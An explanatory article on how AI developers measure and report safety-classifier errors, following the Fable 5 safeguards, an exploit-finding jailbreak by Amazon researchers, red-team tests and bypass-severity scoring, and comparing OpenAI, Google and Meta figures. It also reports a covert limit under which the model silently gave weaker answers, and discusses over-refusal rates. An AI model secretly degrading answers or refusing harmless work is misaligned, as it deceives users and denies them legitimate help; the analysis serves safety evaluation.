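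## What happened when Anthropic moved the thresholds on Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Over the following months, it tightened the cybersecurity classifiers, then loosened both those and the biology classifiers. It published figures for how much the loosening reduced blocks and fallbacks, but much less about the harmful requests the classifiers missed.

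### The launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

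Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these a "safety margin". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin exists because classifiers make mistakes and people can trick them. With the margin, a dangerous request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe, which in effect means a lower threshold for blocking. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch.

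*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it expanded the block because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and models had become better at real scientific work. It launched with such a broad block because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary setting, since people who don't work in biology lost very little. But because the classifier flagged nearly all biology queries, the launch setting shows little about how well it could tell dangerous biology from harmless biology.

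Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects higher figures from outside testers.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with any intervention | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general test of AI models | about 8% |
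| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. The classifiers therefore flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, since Fable 5 answered 55.56% itself.

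These figures can all be right because they have different denominators. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of ten requests each. Forty sessions contain five biology questions each, and the classifier flags those 200 questions and nothing else. The rate is then 4% per session (40 of 1,000), 2% per request (200 of 10,000) and 100% per biology question. A biologist would rarely get an answer from Fable 5, even though a programmer might never have a request flagged.

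None of these is strictly a false-positive rate, because the flagged requests include any dangerous ones, but dangerous requests are probably so rare that the difference is tiny.

What happened after a flag also depended on how people used the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests as a fallback. Through the programming interface, flagged requests were refused unless the developer had turned on the fallback.

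### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model still answered these requests, but Anthropic had set it to give weaker answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

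The safeguard drew strong criticism. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Anthropic argued that the safeguard avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. By the next day it had decided to make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

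Lambert objected to only some of the restrictions. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights and intellectually consistent in using them.

Whether users can see the intervention matters for false alarms as well as for trust. In a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.03% is 3,000 requests. A user whose harmless request triggers a visible fallback can complain or try another model, but one who doesn't know about the intervention may rely on a deliberately weakened answer, and the developer gets no complaint to show that the threshold is too low.

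When a safeguard is hidden, people trying to get around it can't easily tell which attempts have failed. A visible safeguard gives them that information, so it may need a lower threshold to be equally hard to evade. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined these classifiers to respond to new threats.

### One bypass, counted two ways

On Friday, June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the White House's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

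The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Kahn (2026), the technique was essentially to tell the model, "Fix this code."

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix this problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls after he refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic thought the problem was minor. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other models had the same capability. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who examined the flaw, found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

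Whether the classifier failed depends on which requests it was supposed to catch. After the suspension, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
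| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Suppose a classifier is set to block 1,000 test requests, 400 in the top two categories and 600 in the safety margin. A bypass then gets 150 of the margin requests through.

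| Measure | Before the bypass | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intended blocks that happen | 100% | 85% |
| Recall on the top two categories | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 40% | 47% |

The classifier has a serious weakness by the first measure, but the bypass does no harm by the other two. It even improves precision, because every request it gets through would otherwise have been a false alarm.

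Anthropic's evidence for the second view is fairly strong. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If anyone can get the same answer elsewhere, a miss counts for little under the cost rule. But the demonstration doesn't fit well in the safety margin, since Anthropic's own list includes exploit development among the things Fable 5 should block. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about what the same prompt might have revealed in more difficult code. Anthropic's count is the better guide to the harm done, and the government's to how reliably the classifier blocked what Anthropic had set it to block.

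Under these categories, the right label for a request also depends on what other companies' models can do. Finding a particular vulnerability is high-risk if only Fable 5 can do it, and low-risk once widely available models can. A classifier's recall could therefore change when a competitor releases a better model, even if the classifier and the requests stay the same.

### Blocking one technique

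The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

The "over 99%" figure is recall on a single technique. Suppose the technique accounts for 2% of dangerous requests, and the old classifier missed all of those but caught 90% of the rest. Catching over 99% of the requests that use the technique raises overall recall from 88.2% to about 90.2%. If the old classifier caught only half of the rest, overall recall rises from 49% to about 51%, and Anthropic could still report "over 99%".

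The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work.

Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that other models could also do. If that is right, preventing it justified very few extra false alarms, and the new classifier is hard to justify by the harm it prevents. It makes more sense as a step Anthropic had to take to get the model back online. Someone who shares the government's view of the risk would value the fix itself more. Anthropic reports that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

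Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticized the government's handling of the case. He welcomed the end of the controls but said the administration's record showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking." Anthropic argued that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when a bypass called for action.

### A scale for the severity of bypasses

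Anthropic's proposed standard is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, an early draft that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a bypass on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
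- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

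Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it then would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it. The same bypass today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique in that report would also be CJS-0, even though it was simple and is now public.

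The scale accounts for severity, which ordinary recall ignores. But it rates only bypasses that somebody has found, and it doesn't show how often the classifier misses dangerous requests. Because it measures severity against existing tools, two companies whose models can do the same harmful thing can each give their own bypass a low score because the other model exists. Those scores correctly reflect the extra harm from one more bypass, but they could leave neither company with much reason to fix its model first.

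### 85% fewer biology fallbacks

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples, so the update changed the classifier's scores as well as the boundary. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

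The announcement gives no miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean 99% or 80%. Readers can't infer the miss rate from the 85% drop in fallbacks either, because nearly all the requests that triggered them were probably harmless. Suppose the old classifier flagged 100,000 biology requests a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 15,000. Those 15,000 could include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them.

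| Dangerous requests still caught | Reduction in fallbacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier: 10 | – | 0.010% |
| New classifier: all 10 | 85% | 0.067% |
| New classifier: 5 | 85% | 0.033% |
| New classifier: 2 | 85% | 0.013% |

Precision improves in every case, even if the new classifier misses eight of the ten dangerous requests that the old one caught. Better precision is therefore no evidence that recall held up. There is some reason to expect that it did, because rules that explicitly allow questions about lab results shouldn't make a classifier much worse at recognizing weapons work. But the update also made it more useful to disguise a dangerous question as a medical or educational one.

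The August announcement applied the 85% cut to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If a tenth of the original fallbacks came from professional research and those continued, an 85% cut in the elementary ones would reduce the total by only 76.5%. Cutting the total by 85% would require a 94% cut in the elementary ones.

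### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and said Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the change as a response to a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had said in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

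Part of the 60% reduction comes from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic considers mostly defensive, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often look for them. Suppose that 40 of every 100 interventions on Fable 5 were for vulnerability searches in source code. Allowing those searches would cut interventions by 40% even if the classifier got no better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Such a policy change can also affect measured recall.

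The meaning of "false positive" also varies. In June, Anthropic used the term for harmless requests that it blocked on purpose as part of the safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude the margin. If it does, a company could widen its safety margin and refuse more harmless requests without reporting more false positives. The card also gives evidence of a real improvement. In a sample of real traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less purely defensive coding work than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.

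The card reports recall for cybersecurity, whereas the August announcement did not report recall. It says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, which covers all the harmful categories together. This is reassuring about plainly harmful requests of the kinds tested, but a classifier with the top score could have become worse on harder requests without the test showing it. The card has no matching section on the coverage of the biology classifiers, although Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's.

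The model's own refusals became somewhat less dependable at the same time. Without the extra safeguards or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. It also did worse than Mythos 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons. Much of the gap in single requests came from questions about illegal drugs, and the system prompt Anthropic uses in its Claude.ai app raised the overall figure to 99.5%. For customers who use the model without that prompt, a harmful request that the classifier misses is somewhat more likely to get a harmful answer than before.

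Tests by outsiders provide better evidence about deliberate evasion. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded after review that all 11 involved only requests its policy allows, so it counted none as a miss. But in four cases the testers got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but these four cases would still appear in a count of completed projects, though not in a count of missed requests.

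Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Its true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity (CJS-4) bypass for Fable 5.1, but undiscovered or less severe bypasses could still exist.

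The newest release, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programs. Verification can reduce false alarms for professionals without loosening the classifiers for everyone else, though this depends on checking applicants well.

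How cautious the biology classifiers need to be depends on how dangerous the model is without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the new model does not reach the company's next tier of biological risk. But he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what test result would have put the model in that tier.

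## How does the choice of error change the safety a developer reports?

On the day in the earlier example, the classifier processed 10 million requests. It caught 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, missed 10 and raised about 10,000 false alarms. Five headlines about that day would all be true:

- The classifier is 99.9% accurate.
- It stops 90% of dangerous requests.
- It misses one request in a million.
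- More than 99% of its flags are wrong.
- It affects 0.1% of users' harmless requests.

Accuracy counts both errors together, but about 10,000 of the 10,010 errors are false alarms, so it hardly reflects the misses.

The second headline counts misses and leaves out false alarms. The third also counts misses, but it divides them by all requests, so it depends on how many people ask for something dangerous. If dangerous requests fell to 10 a day and the classifier stopped working, it would miss all 10, and the developer could still publish the same headline.

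The last two headlines are based on the same false alarms and leave out missed requests. They sound so different because one divides the false alarms by 10,090 flagged requests and the other by almost 10 million harmless ones. The 0.1% is also an average, so virologists could have a much larger share of their harmless requests flagged.

A change can also improve one headline figure and worsen another. The table compares this day's results with those at the lower threshold discussed earlier, which gave 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

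| Headline figure | Error it counts | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Both, mostly false alarms | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Dangerous requests stopped | Misses | 90% | 95% |
| Misses per million requests | Misses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flags that are wrong | False alarms | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | 0.1% | 1% |

A developer that lowers the threshold can report half as many misses, and a critic can reply that false alarms rose tenfold. If the developer later raises the threshold again, it can report 90% fewer false alarms. Anthropic used this second kind of figure in its headline for the biology update to Fable 5, which reported an 85% cut in fallbacks.

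### Success rates and error rates

A developer can also make the same change look large or small by choosing whether to report successes or failures. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes "slight improvements" in how Claude Opus 4.1 handled requests that break the company's rules. The share of harmless responses rose from 97.27% to 98.76%, so the share of harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The error rate is the better guide when success is close to 100%, because the harm comes from the failures.

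The same applies to false alarms. At launch, Anthropic reported interventions in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Interconnects quotes the figure as no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, which sounds better.

### What OpenAI publishes

The fullest classifier figures are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). ChatGPT agent had two classifiers for biology. The first flagged content related to biology, and the second, a reasoning model, decided whether that content was dangerous enough to block.

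OpenAI tested the first classifier on examples representing real traffic and set its threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. The classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The second classifier had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use cases. Biology experts labeled those examples by hand.

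OpenAI said it had put safety first by aiming for high recall at the expense of precision. The second classifier's results fit this, since they imply about 2.8 false alarms for every miss. But they don't give its false-positive rate, which also depends on how many of the test examples were dangerous:

false-positive rate = recall × ((1 − precision) / precision) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

If half the test examples were dangerous, the classifier flagged 46% of the harmless ones, but if a tenth were dangerous, it flagged 5%. Neither figure would be a good estimate of how often the classifier flags ordinary biology questions, because the test consisted of hard cases.

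The first classifier's low precision does little harm, because a false alarm only sends the conversation to the second classifier. Its 96% recall is for biology in general, not for dangerous requests specifically. If it also flagged 96% of dangerous requests, and the second classifier caught 83.8% of those, the pair would catch about 80%.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reprinted these figures without new tests, because GPT-5 used the same classifiers. But it also included evidence from 277 jailbreak reports that outside attackers submitted through the testing firm Gray Swan. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. Its monitor for the model's replies would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two weren't real successes.

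The monitor's recall on that sample was therefore 58 out of 58. A developer could truthfully report a headline figure of either 100% or 84%, depending on which test it quoted. The 84% is safer to rely on, because the 60 examples represented only six kinds of attack. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a jailbreak that got past every layer, though OpenAI said that developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban.

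For GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI reported only recall for its monitoring system:

| Part of the system | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Check on prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Check on replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The test combined risky or borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Without precision or a false-positive rate, readers can't tell how many harmless conversations the system blocked to reach this recall. They also can't compare the 94.8% with the 83.8% from 2025, because the older figure is for the second classifier alone and the two tests used different examples.

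The cybersecurity figures show that a second check can add little. If "overall" means that at least one check flagged the conversation, adding the check on prompts to the check on replies raised the share of harmful conversations caught by only 0.8 percentage points. If their errors had been independent, the two checks together would have caught about 95%.

### When the tests disagree

OpenAI reports both kinds of error for its models' own refusals in biology. The error rates below are calculated from the success rates in the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

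| Model | Unsafe replies to severe requests | Unsafe replies to dual-use requests | Needless refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI accepted slightly more unsafe replies and got far fewer needless refusals. With GPT-6 Astra, unsafe replies fell sharply and needless refusals doubled. OpenAI called the increase in refusals a "slight regression". That is fair for a rise of 1.1 percentage points, but a biologist would get twice as many needless refusals as before.

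OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, gives a more favorable account. It reports a Pareto improvement in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals across a broad set of difficult conversations, meaning that one improved without the other getting worse. The improvement doesn't hold for the biology test, and the summary gives no refusal rates that would show the difference.

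SecureBio found a similar trade-off when it ran its BioTIER requests on GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so unwanted answers fell by about half. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

SecureBio's 82.9% is much lower than the 99.8% of severe requests that the model alone handled safely in OpenAI's test. Both figures can be correct because OpenAI counted an answer as safe if it gave nothing its policy disallows, whereas SecureBio counted refusals, including replies that didn't substantively answer the question. Some answers in SecureBio's test may have been harmless, and SecureBio had noted that such answers vary in risk.

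The same block can count as a false alarm or a correct catch, depending on who sent the request. GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a vulnerability can be used in an attack. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for verified defenders. For a defender without that access, nearly all those blocked tasks are false alarms. OpenAI could count the same blocks as catches if an attacker had sent the requests.

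### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic also tests its models on separate sets of harmful and harmless requests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, Claude Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of rule-breaking requests safely and refused 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The commentary calls the increase acceptable because the harmless test requests were on sensitive topics.

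The two error rates for Opus 4.5 are almost equal, at 0.22% and 0.23%, but with traffic like the example's they would lead to one harmful reply every four or five days and about 23,000 needless refusals a day. The real number of refusals would be much lower because most users don't ask about sensitive topics. People who disguise their requests would probably get more harmful replies.

Anthropic also makes comparative claims, such as the statement in the summary of its Claude Opus 5 card that the model's over-refusal rates were "among the lowest" of any recent model. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, even though it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1. That count may leave out the harmless requests that fall within the margin.

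Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives safety results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The change was 0.10 percentage points for text and 0.11 for text in several languages. A 0.10-point change is half of a 0.2% error rate but a hundredth of a 10% error rate, so readers need Gemini 3.0 Pro's figure to judge it.

| Model | What the test covered | Result on dangerous requests | Result on harmless requests |
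|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | Second biology classifier, on hard cases | 83.8% recall | 64.7% precision, but no false-positive rate |
| GPT-5.6 | Monitoring system, on hard cases | 94.8% recall in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | No precision or false-positive rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Whole system, on SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% refused | 4.7% refused |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Model's replies | 99.78% handled safely | 0.23% refused |
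| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity safeguards | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model's replies | Changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro | Refusals described as low |

The GPT-6 Astra row is the most useful for deciding how far to trust a product, because an outside organization measured both errors on the whole system. But it doesn't separate requests the classifiers blocked from those the model itself refused. None of these results measures recall on live traffic.

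### Facebook's proactive rate

Social media companies faced the same choice earlier. For years, Facebook publicized a "proactive rate" for hate speech:

proactive rate = posts the company found before users reported them / all posts it acted on

In 2021 this rate was about 97%. It counts only posts that Facebook acted on, so it differs from recall, with which it is easily confused. Recall also takes into account the hateful posts that Facebook never acted on.

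That October, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook employees estimated that the company acted on about 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be right. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts, and the company acts on 400 of them, 388 before anyone reports them. The proactive rate is then 97%, and recall is 4%.

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that prevalence was a better measure. He wrote that hate speech made up about 0.05% of what people viewed and that this share had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He also pointed out that Facebook showed some suspect posts to fewer people instead of removing them.

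Rosen was right that prevalence is more informative than the proactive rate, because Facebook estimated prevalence by sampling what people saw, including posts the company had missed. But like "one missed request in a million", prevalence is low partly because most content is harmless. It doesn't measure what share of hate speech the company caught.

### Meta's choice to miss more

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would "catch less bad stuff" in return for taking down fewer innocent people's posts. Meta kept its automated searches for illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less serious violations, it would rely on someone reporting the post first. The company estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes.

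Meta later said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This figure counts only wrongful removals, which could fall by half without any improvement in judgment if the company removed half as much content. If 15% of removals are wrong, a million removals include 150,000 mistakes, and half a million include 75,000.

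Facebook's figures for the same period give some evidence about the other error. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, a relative increase of between 29% and 50%. Meta called the increase small and attributed it partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Its January estimate had implied 80% to 90%, so precision may have improved only modestly, and much of the fall in mistakes may have come from removing less content. Meta's figures are still more informative than a proactive rate, because readers can see how often removals were wrong and how much violating content people still saw.

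### Why appeals reveal only false alarms

Companies can also estimate their error rate from appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Two very different error rates follow from these counts:

- 42,000 / 11.4 million = 0.4% of bans
- 42,000 / 398,000 = 10.6% of appeals

The first rate counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. But some people who lose an account unfairly give up or open another one instead of appealing. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The first rate also depends on the reviewers, since a company that rejected every appeal would report an error rate of zero.

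Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported region, so neither rate is the error rate of a harmful-request classifier. More importantly, nobody appeals when a classifier misses a dangerous request. If a company stopped banning people in doubtful cases, both appeals and overturned bans would probably fall, and its record would look better no matter how many dangerous users it failed to ban.

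### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break these indicators down by language. A system that works well in English can fail in Maltese, and an average across languages would hide this.

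Article 15 doesn't specify which errors to count. On the day in the example, a company could report an error rate of 0.1% if it divided by all requests, or 99.1% if it divided by only the flagged ones. It could also count overturned appeals, which would leave out the harmful requests that the classifier missed.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to only some of what AI developers do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the parts of Claude.ai within the law's scope from May to December 2025. Anthropic says the required format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The complaint is reasonable, since a form for counting removed posts doesn't easily fit a refused request or a fallback to a weaker model.

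Ofcom, the British communications regulator, advises providers on both errors in its 2024 code of practice on illegal content. Providers that use technology to compare uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse should set it to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. They should consider the risk and prevalence of such images on their service, the share of detections that are false alarms, and how well their other processes identify those false alarms.

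This is close to the cost rule, because the right setting depends on the harm from a miss and on what follows a flag. But Ofcom sets no minimum for precision or recall, and this part of the code covers how to configure the technology, not what to tell the public. Combining the EU's and Ofcom's approaches would work better than either alone. Companies would publish figures, as the EU requires, and report precision and recall separately, since Ofcom already expects providers to weigh both.

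### The figures a reader needs

A two-by-two table has four cells, so readers need four independent figures to reconstruct it. For the day in the example, a developer could publish these:

| Figure | Value | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests processed | 10,000,000 | The total |
| Requests flagged | 10,090 | 9,989,910 unflagged requests |
| Precision, from a random sample of flags | 0.9% | About 90 catches and 10,000 false alarms |
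| Estimated misses, with a range | 10 | Recall of about 90% |

Readers could use these figures to work out all five headlines at the start of this section if they also knew what the developer counts as dangerous and what happens after the classifier flags a request.

The fourth figure is the hardest to get. A developer that can't check enough unflagged requests could instead publish recall from a test set, measured at the threshold it uses in deployment, and describe the test requests. Readers could then estimate the misses:

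misses = catches × (1 − recall) / recall

If a classifier catches 90 harmful requests, a recall of 90% means it missed 10, and a recall of 50% means it missed 90. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test requests match real ones, so a developer with several test sets should publish recall for each.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because they might help attackers. OpenAI leaves such details out of its public summaries, and a list of recall by attack technique would show people which techniques to try. This is a weak reason for withholding the four figures above, which don't identify any particular weakness. OpenAI has already published the more sensitive kind of figure by reporting that its cybersecurity monitoring missed about one in five dangerous test cases. Attackers would learn very little from the false-positive rate, and security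 professionals could use it to see how often the system is likely to block their work.
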